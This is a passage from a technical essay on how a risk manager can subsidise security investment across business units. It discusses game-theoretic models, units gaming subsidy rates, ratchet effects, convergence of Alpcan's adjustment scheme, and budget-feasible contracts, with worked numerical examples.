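Free security also protects against units mistakenly staying out when investing would be in their interest. Suppose that six units each invest only if at least four of the other five do, and that each unsubsidised unit has a 20 percent chance of wrongly staying out. Investing remains worthwhile for the others after one such mistake, but not after two. The chance that it remains worthwhile for the units that make no mistake is 66 percent without free security, 82 percent if two units have it and 100 percent if four do. The later article *Impacts of subsidized security on stability and total social costs* (2010) suggests giving the subsidies to the units most prone to error, which could make universal investment more stable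 and lower total costs.

Zhuang and Bier's calculations favoured giving security to every unit when a third party could supply it more cheaply than the units could, as with antivirus software that costs little to copy, although they couldn't prove that this is always best. They judged it by total social cost, which counts a subsidy only for the resources it uses, so the result doesn't help a risk manager who has money for only two units out of six.

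### A fixed budget and an attacker who chooses

*Who Should Pay the Cost*, by Wang, An and Chan, adds a fixed budget to the problem. A government, modelled on the British one, divides the budget among firms, which can spend it only on security. Each firm then decides whether to invest, while an attacker who wants to cause as much loss as possible chooses whom to attack. A successful attack may spread from one unprotected firm to others.

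If the attacker can hit every firm at once, it will, and the firms play a larger version of the two-unit game. Finding the best division of the budget is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof translates the knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items that fit in a bag, into a choice of firms. Each firm is an item whose weight is the payment it needs before it will invest and whose value is the gain it brings when it does.

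Choosing firms by their return per unit of money doesn't always bring the largest total gain. Suppose the budget is 10, one firm needs 6 and brings a gain of 12, and two others need 5 each and bring 9 each. The first firm gives the best return per unit of money, but paying it leaves 4, which is too little for either of the others. Paying the other two brings 18. With six business units, a manager can check all 64 combinations. For 50 firms, Wang and colleagues used a standard solver, which took five minutes on average.

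In five randomly generated cases of 50 firms, the budget ranged up to a billion, about a third of the cost of securing all 50. In three cases, the number of investing firms grew smoothly with the budget. In the other two, a single step up in the budget brought in 16 or 25 more firms, and the government's results improved sharply. A manager whose spending is still below such a jump could see little result for some time and conclude too early that subsidies don't work.

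These budgets may be too low for a cautious manager, because Wang and colleagues assume that when several equilibria are possible, firms settle on the one that is best for the government. Under this assumption, the best subsidy in the two-unit game is zero, since both units investing is already an equilibrium. The assumption removes the problem that tipping is supposed to solve, so a jump in their results may mark the budget at which wide investment becomes possible, not certain.

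If the attacker can hit only one firm, there is usually no stable pattern of who invests, because a firm that is safe from attack has no reason to pay for security and an unprotected firm attracts the attack. The firms and the attacker therefore randomise their choices. For this case, Wang and colleagues found an algorithm that quickly computes the government's best way to divide the subsidy, in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of firms.

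For example, three firms each stand to lose 100. Each will invest if its chance of attack exceeds its cost of investing divided by its expected loss from an attack.

| Firm | Expected loss if attacked | Expected damage to all firms | Cost of security | Chance of attack at which it invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 15 | 0.5 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 12 | 0.6 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 6 | 0.6 |

The attacker has one attack, so the three firms' chances of being attacked add up to 1. Their thresholds for investing add up to 1.7, so the attacker can't threaten all three enough to make them invest. The attacker concentrates on A and B, and the expected damage is 40.

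If subsidies bring the sum of the thresholds below 1, all three firms invest, because any firm that stayed out would face an attack likely enough to make it invest. A subsidy of 1 lowers C's threshold by 0.1, B's by 0.05 and A's by 0.03. The manager should therefore pay C's full cost of 6 and give B slightly more than 2. This subsidy of a little over 8 secures all three firms, whose security costs 33 in total. Dividing the same money equally, or in proportion to the firms' losses, leaves an expected damage of 20.

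With a budget of only 6, it is best to give it all to B, which halves the damage to 20. The algorithm as published finds this division but then starts again, pays C first, and ends with a damage of 40. Keeping the best division found along the way would avoid this.

Wang and colleagues propose a rule of thumb for cases where the attacker can launch several attacks. The government splits its budget into ten portions, simulates how the firms and the attacker would respond, and gives each portion to the firm where it helps most. They tested the rule on random groups of 12 to 20 firms, with an attacker able to hit four or six of them. It did better than dividing the budget equally or in proportion to each firm's potential loss, though by less when the attacker could hit fewer firms. It still did better than both when the government misjudged the chances of contagion by up to 10 percent.

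All these tests were simulations. In those with random firms, an attack on one firm had, on average, an even chance of spreading to any given neighbour, which is very high. The budget would have covered roughly 40 to 70 percent of the cost of security for everyone, far more than most governments could offer. The two real networks recorded social ties in a highland tribe and among the monks of a monastery, and their costs and losses were invented. The results support choosing recipients carefully over dividing money by a simple formula, but they are weak evidence of how much a government would gain with real firms.

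### Targeted lump sums or proportional rates

If a unit can only join or stay out, a lump sum for joining and a proportional subsidy are the same payment. The remaining choice is whether to concentrate the offers on a few units or spread them by a rule such as Alpcan's.

In the two-unit game, suppose both units matter equally to the project and the budget is 3. Alpcan's rule would pay each unit 1.5, which isn't enough to get either to go first, while offering just over 2 to one unit would bring in both. But the adjustment loop might still happen to bring in both. While neither unit joins, the manager pays nothing, so in the standard version λ falls and the rates rise. When the rates pass 2, both units join and the payments due exceed 4. The manager then lowers the rates to 1.5, and both units stay because each now saves money by investing when the other does.

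The loop has reached the tipping point without anyone reporting a cost. But it exceeded the budget for a time, and it still pays 3 in every period for investment that would now continue without a subsidy. In Alpcan's printed version, where λ can't fall, units that start with offers below 2 never join.

Targeting needs better information, because a small error can make the subsidy fail. If unit 1's cost is 19 instead of 18, an offer of 2.1 only lowers it to 16.9, and nobody invests. In this game, a more generous offer of just over 4 is enough for any cost up to 20, and above that unit 2 wouldn't follow anyway. The organisation's gain is still several times the payment.

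Proportional rates work better than lump sums when units choose how much to invest and the project needs a contribution from all of them. They also suit units that cut back when a neighbour invests, as under Alpcan's influence matrix. In the six-unit example, subsidising a few units does not bring in the rest, so lump sums could beat proportional rates only if the manager knew every unit's private benefit and tailored the offers accordingly.

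Alpcan's own project has a part of each kind. A unit either opens its networks to the project or doesn't, but it can then assign more or fewer staff to the new system. A manager could pay a few well-chosen units a lump sum to join at the start and keep the rest of the budget for a proportional subsidy on staff. The lump sums will bring in the other units only if each finds the shared system more useful when more units are connected to it.

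## Can units profit by gaming the subsidy?

So far, the units have treated their subsidy rates as fixed. In Alpcan's scheme, the manager revises the rates after seeing what the units invest, so a unit that understands the scheme can get better terms by investing less. The gain is large for a unit that receives much of the budget and negligible for one that receives little. In the six-unit example, unit 1 acting alone can undo more than a third of what the subsidy achieves.

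### What the proof covers

Alpcan calls the scheme strategy-proof because a deviation raises a unit's cost in the round when it happens. The same is true of any scheme that announces a rate and lets units choose. A scheme would pass this test even if the manager openly halved next month's rate for whichever unit invested most. Strategy-proof usually means that honest behaviour is best for each unit over the whole scheme, whatever the others do. Alpcan's own definition, that no player gains from cheating, isn't limited to one round either.

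Once the rates have settled, unit 1 invests 0.941 at a rate of 2.04. If it cuts its investment to 0.55 and stays there while the other five keep responding to their rates as before, the units together claim less than the budget, so the manager lowers λ and every rate rises.

| Round | Unit 1's rate | Unit 1's gain or loss compared with investing 0.941 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 2.28 | +0.02 |
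| 3 | 2.45 | +0.11 |
| 4 | 2.54 | +0.16 |
| Settled | 2.58 | +0.18 |

Unit 1 recovers its loss by the third round and then gains about 0.18 per round. If the manager uses the rounds only for planning and pays only after the figures have settled, unit 1 avoids even the first loss.

Unit 1 now looks to the manager like a unit with a much smaller private benefit, because an honest unit would invest 0.55 at a rate of 2.58 if its α were 0.23 instead of 0.9. If the manager instead asked the units for their benefits and calculated the rates from the answers, unit 1 could get the same result by reporting 0.23. Alpcan rejected that method because units could lie, but a unit can mislead the manager in the same way through the investments it chooses during the rounds of adjustment.

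In the printed algorithm, λ can't fall, so a unit gains nothing by cutting back after the rates have settled. It has more reason to hold back earlier, while the units' claims exceed the budget, because any rise in λ is permanent.

### A contest for a fixed budget

When F is a weighted sum, the rule pays each unit the budget B times s_i, the unit's share of F. The manager is in effect running a contest with a prize of B, which the units divide in proportion to what they contribute. When one unit invests more, its share rises and the other units' shares fall.

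An anticipating unit takes this into account. If it invests a little more, F rises too, so its payment rises by less than its rate:

d(B s_i)/dx_i = p_i (1 − s_i)

The unit stops where U_i' = β_i − p_i(1 − s_i), so it counts only the fraction 1 − s_i of its rate p_i. At the price-taking outcome, unit 1 supplies 64 percent of F, so it would count only 36 percent of its rate of 2.04, or about 0.73. Unit 6 supplies about 1 percent of F and would count nearly all of its rate.

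Unit 1 can work this out without knowing anything about the other units. Its share is its own payment divided by the budget, and most divisions could find out both numbers.

If all six units anticipate, the example changes as follows.

| Unit | Investment without subsidy | Investment if price-taking | Investment if anticipating | Own spending if price-taking | Own spending if anticipating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
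| 1 | 0.300 | 0.941 | 0.550 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.233 | 0.354 | 0.374 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.267 | 0.321 | 0.337 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.133 | 0.146 | 0.150 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.200 | 2.200 | 1.874 | 3.60 | 2.62 |

F falls from 1.17 to 0.88, which removes 44 percent of the improvement over the 0.52 achieved without a subsidy. Most of the drop comes from unit 1, since F would be 0.93 if only unit 1 anticipated. The smaller units invest slightly more than before because unit 1's lower investment raises their rates.

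The manager still spends the whole budget of 3. Without a subsidy, unit 1 spends 0.90 of its own money on the project. As an anticipating unit, it spends 0.16 and gets 1.49 from the manager. With logarithmic benefits, an anticipating unit uses B s_i² of its subsidy to replace its own money, where B is the budget and s_i is the unit's share. The manager therefore loses the budget times the sum of the squared shares. Competition regulators use the same sum, applied to market shares, to measure market concentration.

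Gaming is therefore a bigger risk for a manager who concentrates the budget. As shown earlier, the best use of the budget under proportional rates was to spend all of it on unit 1, which raised F to 1.32. But if the manager adjusts unit 1's rate until the whole budget is spent, unit 1 collects 3 no matter how much it invests. It would then go back to investing 0.30, and F would fall back to 0.52.

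Alpcan's other mechanism, which maximises the sum of private benefits, is also a contest when units don't protect one another. Each unit gets a share of the budget equal to its share of total security spending. Unit 1's share here is only a quarter, so anticipation does less harm, lowering total investment from 2.20 to 2.01.

The units could gain even more by acting together. If all six cut back to what they would invest without a subsidy, their shares would still add up to 1, and they would still collect the whole subsidy of 3. Such an agreement would be hard to hide or to keep. λ would fall until unit 1's rate reached 4.6, well above its cost of 3, and every unit would then be tempted to invest more than it had promised. A manager could prevent this by never setting a rate above a unit's cost.

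### When the payment becomes a fixed sum

A weighted sum is the easy case. Alpcan's general treatment assumes that F has diminishing returns, and then a unit that invests more also lowers its own marginal contribution, on which its rate depends. Suppose F = Σ γ_i ln x_i. Unit i's marginal contribution is γ_i/x_i, so its rate is γ_i/(λx_i) and its payment is

p_i x_i = γ_i/λ = B γ_i / Σ γ_j

The investment cancels out. In the six-unit example, the weights add up to 2.3, so unit 1 receives 3 × 0.8/2.3, or 1.04, whether it invests 0.1 or 10.

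Price-taking units don't notice this. They respond to the rate they see and together still invest 2.20, as they did with a weighted sum. Anticipating units see that the payment is a lump sum and invest a total of 1.20, the same as without a subsidy, so the manager spends 3 and gets no extra investment.

Many objectives lie between these extremes. If F is the sum of γ_i x_i^a, with a between 0 and 1, an anticipating unit counts the fraction a(1 − s_i) of its rate. When a = ½, even a tiny unit counts only about half of its rate.

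Most real projects probably have diminishing returns in each unit's contribution, since the first engineer a division assigns to a monitoring system is likely to be more useful than the fifth. A manager who estimates marginal contributions carefully and updates the rates every round is therefore more exposed to gaming than one who sets each unit's weight at the start and never changes it.

### What network pricing shows

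The same contest arises when users compete for a fixed resource. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) analyses a network link of fixed capacity, where each user offers a payment and receives capacity in proportion to it. If users take the price as given, the outcome maximises their total benefit. If they anticipate how their payments affect the price, each counts only a fraction (1 − its share of the capacity) of its marginal benefit, as in the subsidy contest. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that total benefit is then still at least three quarters of the maximum.

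A simple example gets arbitrarily close to this limit. One large user values each unit of capacity at 1, and many tiny users value it at ½. The best outcome gives all the capacity to the large user. But the large user holds back its payment to keep the price down, and ends up with only half. The total benefit is then ½ × 1 + ½ × ½, or three quarters of the maximum.

In the six-unit example, anticipation also leaves F at about three quarters of its price-taking level, but the match with the network result is a coincidence. The proof for networks measures how well the users divide the capacity and doesn't count their payments. A risk manager cares little about how the units divide the budget in itself, and mainly about their "payments", which are the investments the project needs. Johari and Tsitsiklis mention that economists call the same scheme a raffle and have studied it as a way to raise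 money for charity, and the risk manager is in the charity's position.

The three-quarters floor does not hold in a raffle. Suppose identical units get no private benefit from security and invest only for the subsidy. If they treat their subsidy rates as fixed, together they spend the whole budget on the project. If they anticipate how their own investments change those rates, two units together spend half the budget, ten units spend 90 percent, and a single unit spends almost nothing.

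Even for networks, the guaranteed minimum depends on the assumptions. In a companion paper, Johari and Tsitsiklis let the network expand its capacity at a cost, and found that anticipation could then reduce the surplus by up to 34 percent. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015) treats users who don't know what the capacity is worth to the others, as a company's divisions usually don't. The guaranteed share of the maximum then drops to about 38 percent, though this is a worst case. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) changes the sharing formula so that the loss can be made as small as desired while everyone pays the same price per unit. The new formula is still meant to divide capacity well, so it doesn't directly help a manager who wants more investment.

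Economists who study central planning have also examined the assumption that people look only one step ahead. In the procedures they analysed, a planning office repeatedly questions participants and adjusts its plan to decide how much of a public good to provide and who pays for it. Laroque and Champsaur (1982), in *Strategic Behavior in Decentralized Planning Procedures*, supposed that participants consider how their answers will affect them over a longer period. As that period grows, the outcome approaches one in which each participant pays for the public good at a personal price that reflects its own marginal benefit. This outcome is efficient, but the planning office loses any significant influence over who ends up richer or poorer. Losing influence would be worse for a risk manager, because the whole purpose of the subsidy is to influence the units.

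### The ratchet effect

In the contest, a unit that invests more lowers everyone's rate. A unit has a stronger reason to hold back if its good performance leads the manager to offer worse terms later to that unit in particular. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described basing future targets partly on current performance as almost universal in economic planning. An enterprise then has to weigh the reward for doing well now against tougher targets later. The resulting tendency to hold back is called the ratchet effect.

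*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies a planner who can't promise how the terms will change. The planner buys output from a firm that may be productive or unproductive, and learns which from how much the firm produces. For example, output y might cost a productive firm y²/4 and an unproductive one y²/2, while the planner pays 1 per unit.

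1. In the first period, the productive firm's best output is 2, which brings a profit of 1. If it copies the unproductive firm and produces 1, its profit is 0.75, so hiding its productivity costs it 0.25.
2. In the second period, the planner deducts a fixed charge that leaves the firm it thinks it faces with no profit. The charge is 1 for a productive firm and 0.5 for an unproductive one.
3. A productive firm that the planner takes for an unproductive one therefore makes 0.5 in the second period, and one that has revealed itself makes nothing. If the firm cares equally about both periods, hiding pays.

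The planner would have to pay at least 1.41 per unit in the first period to rule out hiding altogether, since hiding would then cost the firm 0.5. Freixas and colleagues found that the planner often should pay more at the start than would be best in a single period, to learn what kind of firm it faces. In some cases the planner does even better with first-period terms so poor that an unproductive firm produces nothing, because a productive firm can then hide only by producing nothing too. A risk manager whose project needs every business unit could hardly use such terms, because they would drive the weaker units out.

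When F is a weighted sum, Alpcan's rule produces only a mild ratchet effect, because λ is the same for all units and the manager doesn't use what a unit's behaviour reveals about that unit. The effect is stronger when F has diminishing returns, since a unit's own investment then lowers its rate. It would also be stronger if the manager used the corrected condition for the rates, which accounts for how much each unit would invest anyway. That condition directs the budget better, but it gives a lower rate to a unit that has shown it will invest a lot. Baselines set from past investment give units the same reason to hold back.

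The evidence that people behave this way is mixed. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory simulation of employment, but these almost disappeared when the experimenters introduced competition in the labour market. A company's division can't take its security work to another headquarters, so its position is closer to the version without competition.

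Surveys of senior managers suggest otherwise. *The Ratchet Effect*, which draws on nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, confirms that companies raise targets after good performance. But managers who had done well reported that their next targets were easier to reach, although the ratchet effect implies that they should be harder. This pattern was stronger where the company could make credible long-term commitments. The surveys record managers' judgements of their targets and don't measure effort, but they suggest that many companies let good performers keep part of what they gain. A headquarters can do this at its discretion, but not with a formula that recalculates every rate in every round.

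### Rates fixed in advance

The most direct remedy is to announce the rates at the start and keep them fixed until the project ends. Units then can't influence their rates, so they really are price takers. The manager can also concentrate the budget on the most useful unit without giving it a reason to hold back.

The drawback is that the manager has to choose the rates without the rounds of adjustment that were supposed to find them. Suppose the manager in the six-unit example announces rates that would be right if each unit of investment cost 3, but the true cost is 2.8. That 7 percent error leads the business units to claim 3.63, which is 21 percent over budget. Cutting all payments by the same percentage would keep them within budget but bring back the contest, since each business unit's payment would again depend on its share of the total.

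Keeping a reserve is safer. If the manager sets fixed rates that should cost 2.5 and holds back the other 0.5, F reaches 1.06. If the manager instead keeps changing the rates and units anticipate the changes, F reaches 0.88, even though the manager spends the full 3. Fixed rates that cost 1.74 would be enough to match that. In this example, a manager with rough estimates of the units' benefits would do better to set fixed rates from them than to search for the exact rates by trial and adjustment.

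If a manager took the estimates from a trial run, the units would have a reason to hold back investment during the trial. Mechanisms that reward units for stating their true preferences could also provide the estimates, but they rely on different payments.

Freixas and colleagues note in the working-paper version that a planner is always at least as well off making a binding commitment, because it could commit to doing what it would have done anyway. They suggest that planners rarely do so because a successor may not feel bound by the promise, designing terms for several years and many firms is expensive, and new information may arrive that the planner wants to use. A security manager faces all three problems, and the third is especially awkward because a new kind of attack can change which unit matters most.

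Committing to a procedure for revising the rates is weaker than committing to the rates themselves. Alpcan's algorithm is such a procedure, and units that think ahead can exploit it because they know exactly how the manager will respond.

### Many small units

With a weighted sum, the gaming shrinks as the units' shares get smaller. If each of the six units were split into two independent halves, F would be 1.00 even if all twelve halves anticipated their effect on the price. If each unit were split into ten independent parts, F would be 1.13, close to the price-taking level of 1.17.

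*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) turns this into a general standard. Truth-telling has to be best for a participant who takes prices as given, and nearly best for everyone when there are many participants. Azevedo and Budish consider this a useful fallback when full strategy-proofness can't be achieved. Their earlier paper, *Strategyproofness for "Price Takers" as a Desideratum for Market Design*, distinguishes manipulations that vanish as the market grows from those that persist.

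Under Alpcan's rule, whether manipulation vanishes as the number of units grows depends on F. It vanishes when F is a weighted sum but persists when F = Σ γ_i ln x_i, because a unit's payment then doesn't depend on its investment, however small the unit is. Even with many small units, a manager therefore needs to base the rates on weights that don't fall as a unit invests more.

The manager seldom chooses the number of units. Splitting a division on paper has no effect if one person still decides for both halves, because the halves will act as a single unit with the combined share. Smaller units may also contribute less when they protect one another, since each gets less of the benefit of its own security.

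### Revising the rates less often

A manager who wants to keep adjusting the rates can limit gaming by adjusting them more slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) studies a leader who repeatedly sets terms for people who plan ahead but care less about the distant future. If the leader waits long enough before reacting to their behaviour, they gain little by misleading the leader and act almost as if they looked only one step ahead. The paper suggests collecting data on their behaviour in batches and changing the terms only between batches.

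How well slower rate revision deters gaming depends on how impatient the units are. A division that expects to exist for decades hardly discounts a gain that is six months away, though its head may expect to have moved on by then. Delay also does little to deter small cuts in investment. If unit 1 cuts its investment from 0.941 to 0.905, it loses only about 0.0007 per round while its rate stays the same, and gains about 0.04 per round once the rates adjust. To make this cut unprofitable, the manager would have to make the unit wait more than 50 rounds for each round at the better rate. Slower revision makes large cuts unattractive, but a patient unit will still cut its investment slightly.

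Slower revision also delays the project. The rates need 10 to 15 rounds to settle, so if the manager revised them once a quarter, settling would take two and a half to nearly four years, longer than many security projects last.

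## What must the risk manager know, and does the scheme settle?

The manager needs information to set the subsidy rates, whether they are fixed in advance or revised every round. Alpcan designed both the project scheme and the welfare scheme so that the manager never has to ask the units what security is worth to them, but the manager still needs other information for each scheme.

| Information | Use in the project scheme | Use in the welfare scheme | Likely source |
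|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit's investment | Payments and the budget multiplier λ | The same | Accounts and staff records |
| Each unit's cost | Keeping rates below cost | Setting the rates | Accounts |
| Each unit's marginal contribution to F | Setting the rates | None | Judgement, or trial changes in rates |
| The influence matrix W | None | Setting the rates | Network records, or trial changes in rates |

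### Investments and costs

A unit that is paid according to its reported investment gains by overstating it. At unit 1's settled rate of 2.04, overstating by 0.1 brings in 0.20 at no cost to the unit. The other units lose because the false claim uses up budget, which raises λ and lowers every rate. Someone therefore has to audit the claims.

The project scheme's rate, γ_i/λ, doesn't include the unit's cost. In the welfare scheme without spillovers, the rate is β_i/(1 + λ), so a unit that appears to have higher costs gets a higher rate. If unit 1 convinces the manager that its cost is 3.3 instead of 3, its subsidy rises from 0.75 to 0.85. Alpcan's argument for strategy-proofness covers private benefits but not costs, so the manager should take costs from the accounts rather than the units' own estimates.

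### Marginal contributions

Alpcan expects the manager to estimate these with reasonable accuracy, because it is the manager who sets the objective. Only their ratios matter. If the manager overestimates every unit's contribution by 25 percent, λ settles 25 percent higher and no rate changes. An error about a single unit moves money between units. With the budget of 3, the six-unit example gives these results:

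| What the manager believes | F |
|---|---|
| The true weights | 1.17 |
| Unit 1's weight is 25 percent lower than it is | 1.12 |
| Unit 1's weight is 25 percent higher than it is | 1.21 |
| All six weights are equal | 0.95 |
| Unit 1 has unit 4's weight, and the reverse | 0.83 |
| (No subsidy) | 0.52 |

Overestimating unit 1 improves the result, because the rule pays the most useful unit too little. A manager who knows nothing about the weights and pays every unit the same rate still gets two thirds of the improvement. Confusing the most useful unit with one of the least useful loses about half of the improvement. These errors do limited damage because they can only change which units do the investing. As long as the manager spends the whole budget, the six units invest 2.2 in total whatever the rates.

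The contributions are hard to measure from the project's score. The adjustment loop moves all the rates up and down together, so the investments also move together, and the manager can't tell which unit caused a change in the score. The manager would have to change one unit's rate at a time. Even then, raising unit 6's investment by a third would add only 0.005 to F, and few organisations could score a security project that finely. It is probably better to ask engineers how much the project would gain from one more person from each unit, since the rule tolerates rough answers well.

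### The influence matrix

W contains 30 unknown numbers for six units and 2,450 for fifty. Records of shared systems and past incidents would supply some of them. The risk manager can infer the rest from how units respond to subsidies. A unit whose own subsidy rate stays the same keeps the same target for its effective investment, so it offsets any change in the protection it gets from others. In the two-unit example, a subsidy to unit 1 alone raised its investment by 0.222, and unit 2 cut its own by 0.111. The ratio of these changes, 0.5, is unit 1's influence on unit 2.

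With six units, the manager could change each unit's rate once, in turn, and record how the other five respond. That gives five equations for the five unknown influences on each unit, so six trials are enough for the whole matrix. The method works only if the influences are linear, every unit invests something throughout, and nothing else changes. Units that foresee how the manager will use the trials could also distort them.

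Errors in W matter less than one would expect in Alpcan's welfare formula. In the chain of three units, the correct matrix gives subsidy rates of 0.92, 1.09 and 0.92. A manager who ignored all spillovers would instead pay every unit a rate of 0.96, and the organisation's net gain would fall only from 0.15 to 0.12. The loss is small because the formula mainly rewards units for protecting themselves. The repaired formula rewards only spillovers, so a manager who used it and believed there were none would pay nothing.

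### The convergence proof as printed

To prove that the rates settle, Alpcan replaces the rounds with a continuous law, under which λ and the investments change smoothly over time. The proof covers logarithmic benefits, a weighted-sum F and units that don't protect one another. For the project scheme the law is

dλ/dt = κ_λ (F − B) / λ

dx_i/dt = κ_i (α_i/x_i + γ_i/λ − β_i)

The κ's are positive constants that set the speed of adjustment. The second line makes sense, since a unit keeps raising its investment as long as doing so benefits it. The first line is wrong because total subsidies are F/λ, so overspending is F/λ − B, but the printed line has (F − B)/λ. The printed law therefore settles where F = B, and total subsidies equal the budget there only if λ = 1.

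In the six-unit example, with a budget of 3, the printed law settles at λ ≈ 0.295. F is then 3, and the subsidies total 10.2, more than three times the budget. An F of 3 would pass the project's threshold of 2.5, which is consistent with Alpcan's report that the subsidy passes it. But Alpcan says the reported numbers come from the round-by-round algorithm, which uses the correct expression for spending, so the mistake in the printed law may not have affected them.

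The law that adjusts λ in the welfare scheme has the same fault. It can settle only where the total cost of the investments equals the budget. In the example, the budget is 3, but the six units spend 3.6 even without a subsidy. The law therefore never settles, and λ keeps rising while the subsidies shrink towards zero.

The proof has a second problem. It uses a Lyapunov function, which measures distance from the resting point. If this function always falls, the system must settle. Alpcan's function is half the sum of the squares of the budget term and of each unit's remaining reason to change its investment. The printed derivative contains only negative terms, but differentiating the function under the printed law gives others that can be positive. For example, suppose λ is 1 and the units have settled at the resulting rates, so that F is 0.65. The law then lowers λ, as it should, but this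 increases the size of the budget term, (F − B)/λ, so the function rises.

### A corrected law

Replacing the first line with the true overspending gives

dλ/dt = κ_λ (F/λ − B)

This law rests where the subsidies add up to B, at the λ of 0.391 found earlier. Linearising, which means keeping only the effects that are proportional to small deviations, shows that it is stable there. Let ℓ be a small deviation of λ from its resting value and y_i a small deviation of unit i's investment. With λ and x_i now standing for the resting values, the deviations follow

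dℓ/dt = (κ_λ/λ) (Σ γ_i y_i − Bℓ)

dy_i/dt = −κ_i (α_i y_i/x_i² + γ_i ℓ/λ²)

A suitable measure of distance is

D = ℓ²/(2κ_λ λ) + Σ y_i²/(2κ_i)

and its derivative is

dD/dt = −Bℓ²/λ² − Σ α_i y_i²/x_i²

Every term is negative, so the deviations die out whatever the speeds κ. The terms that multiply ℓ by y_i cancel because higher investment raises λ, a higher λ lowers investment, and the weights in D make the two effects equal in size. The result holds only near the resting point and under Alpcan's other assumptions, including that units take their rates as given. It does not apply with strong spillovers, where several equilibria can exist.

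### How fast the manager can adjust

Real managers adjust in rounds, so they can overshoot where a smooth law can't. The same small-deviation calculation for the six-unit example, with units that cover 70 percent of the distance in each round, shows that the loop settles if the manager's adjustment factor κ is below about 0.14. Above that, each correction of λ is larger than the error it corrects, and the swings grow. Alpcan's value of 0.05 is below this limit. Near the resting point, it removes more than half of any remaining error per round, and three rounds remove more than 90 percent of the error after a small disturbance, such as a change in one unit's costs. The 10 to 15 rounds that Alpcan reports are for a start from scratch. Alpcan argues that a process that never stops adjusting may be an advantage when conditions keep changing.

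The safe value of κ depends on the unit in which the manager measures money. Alpcan's figures are in millions of dollars. If a manager entered the same budget in thousands, every gap would be a thousand times larger, and κ would have to be 0.00005 to give the same steps.

The printed update never lowers λ, so λ stays at any value above 0.391 once it gets there. Neither the printed proof nor the corrected one covers this case, because both concern update rules that can lower λ.

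The other problem is a subsidy rate that reaches the unit's cost. The unit would then invest up to the upper limit that Alpcan's model assumes. In the example this happens to unit 1 when λ drops to 0.267, not far below the resting value. Capping each rate at 90 percent of the unit's cost would hold unit 1's rate to 2.7 and its chosen investment to 3. To set such a cap, the manager needs at least a cautious estimate of every unit's cost, even in the project scheme.

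### Results that arrive late

The loop assumes that the manager can judge each unit's marginal contribution now, and that each unit knows what more investment would be worth to it. Alpcan's *Dynamic Incentives for Risk Management* drops both assumptions, so neither side learns what the investments achieve until afterwards. The manager still uses subsidies. The paper develops iterative schemes that reach certain objectives without advance knowledge, and analyses their convergence.

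When results arrive late, the manager can still adjust λ, which requires only a record of spending, but has to base the relative rates on past results. Units can also misjudge their own α. If unit 1 believes its α is 0.6 when it is really 0.9, it invests 0.63 instead of 0.94 at a rate of 2.04. From outside, this looks the same as a unit holding back to get a better rate.

Learning from results takes a long time in security because breaches depend so much on luck. Suppose more investment halves a unit's yearly chance of a breach from 20 to 10 percent. A standard statistical test would need records covering about 200 unit-years at each level of investment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Six units would need more than thirty years to produce the records for just one level. A manager who could count blocked attacks or unpatched machines would learn much sooner, but only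 about what those counts measure.

### Work that the manager cannot see

A unit may also spend the money but do the work badly. It can assign staff to the project and let them work on something else, or install a monitoring system whose alarms nobody reads. Alpcan's manager sees x_i, which is money or staff time, and pays for it however well it is used. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

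The higher a unit's subsidy rate, the more it can gain by faking its investment. At a rate of 2.04, unit 1 profits from any sham that costs it less than 2.04, or 68 percent of the cost of a real investment. Unit 6, whose rate is 0.26, profits only if the sham costs less than 9 percent. The rule therefore gives the strongest reason to cheat to unit 1, whose investment matters most.

The usual remedy is to pay for outcomes. Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Feasible Contracts*, studied how to do this with a limited budget. In their model each member of a team either works, at a known cost c_i, or doesn't. The manager can't see who works, only whether the project succeeds, and so promises each unit a payment that is due only on success. A unit works if the payment, multiplied by the amount that its work adds to the chance of success, covers its cost. The smallest promise that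 gets unit i to work is therefore

c_i ÷ (chance of success with the whole team − chance of success without i)

For example, suppose a project's success is worth 100 to the organisation, and each of three identical units can work on it at a cost of 3. If no unit works, the project fails.

| Units that work | Chance of success | What each one adds | Promise to each | Total promised | Expected payment | Actual cost of the work |
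|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 points | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 70% | 20 points | 15 | 30 | 21 | 6 |
| 3 | 80% | 10 points | 30 | 90 | 72 | 9 |

All three units should work, since the third adds 10 to the expected value and costs 3. But when the other two work, each unit knows that the project will probably succeed without it, so the manager must promise it a large subsidy to make its small contribution worth the effort. A manager with a budget of 30 can afford only two units.

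A manager with only a few units can check every team. For larger numbers, Feldman and colleagues proved that if the units' contributions have diminishing returns, an efficient algorithm can always find a team within the budget that achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible result. This holds whether the manager wants to maximise the chance of success, the value left after payments, or the total value minus the cost of the work. The guaranteed fraction may be small, since a single step in their proof for a somewhat broader class of projects can lose a factor of 41. If each unit adds a fixed amount to the chance of success regardless of the others, the algorithm can get as close to the best result as the manager likes.

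They also calculated how much a smaller budget can lower the chance of success. Suppose the budget falls from B to b but is still enough to get any single unit to work alone. With diminishing returns, the best achievable chance of success falls by a factor of at most 2B/b, rounded up, minus 1. Halving the budget can therefore cut that chance to a third at worst. Even a tiny cut can halve the chance, since a budget that is exactly enough for two equally useful units pays for only one if it shrinks by a cent.

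A budget limit can also make it uncertain whether a unit will work. If a unit's work costs half the project's value and guarantees success, and the budget is exactly half, even the largest promise the manager can afford leaves the unit indifferent between working and not working. Without the limit, the manager could promise slightly more, and the unit would work. This is a good reason to keep a small reserve, as with fixed subsidy rates.

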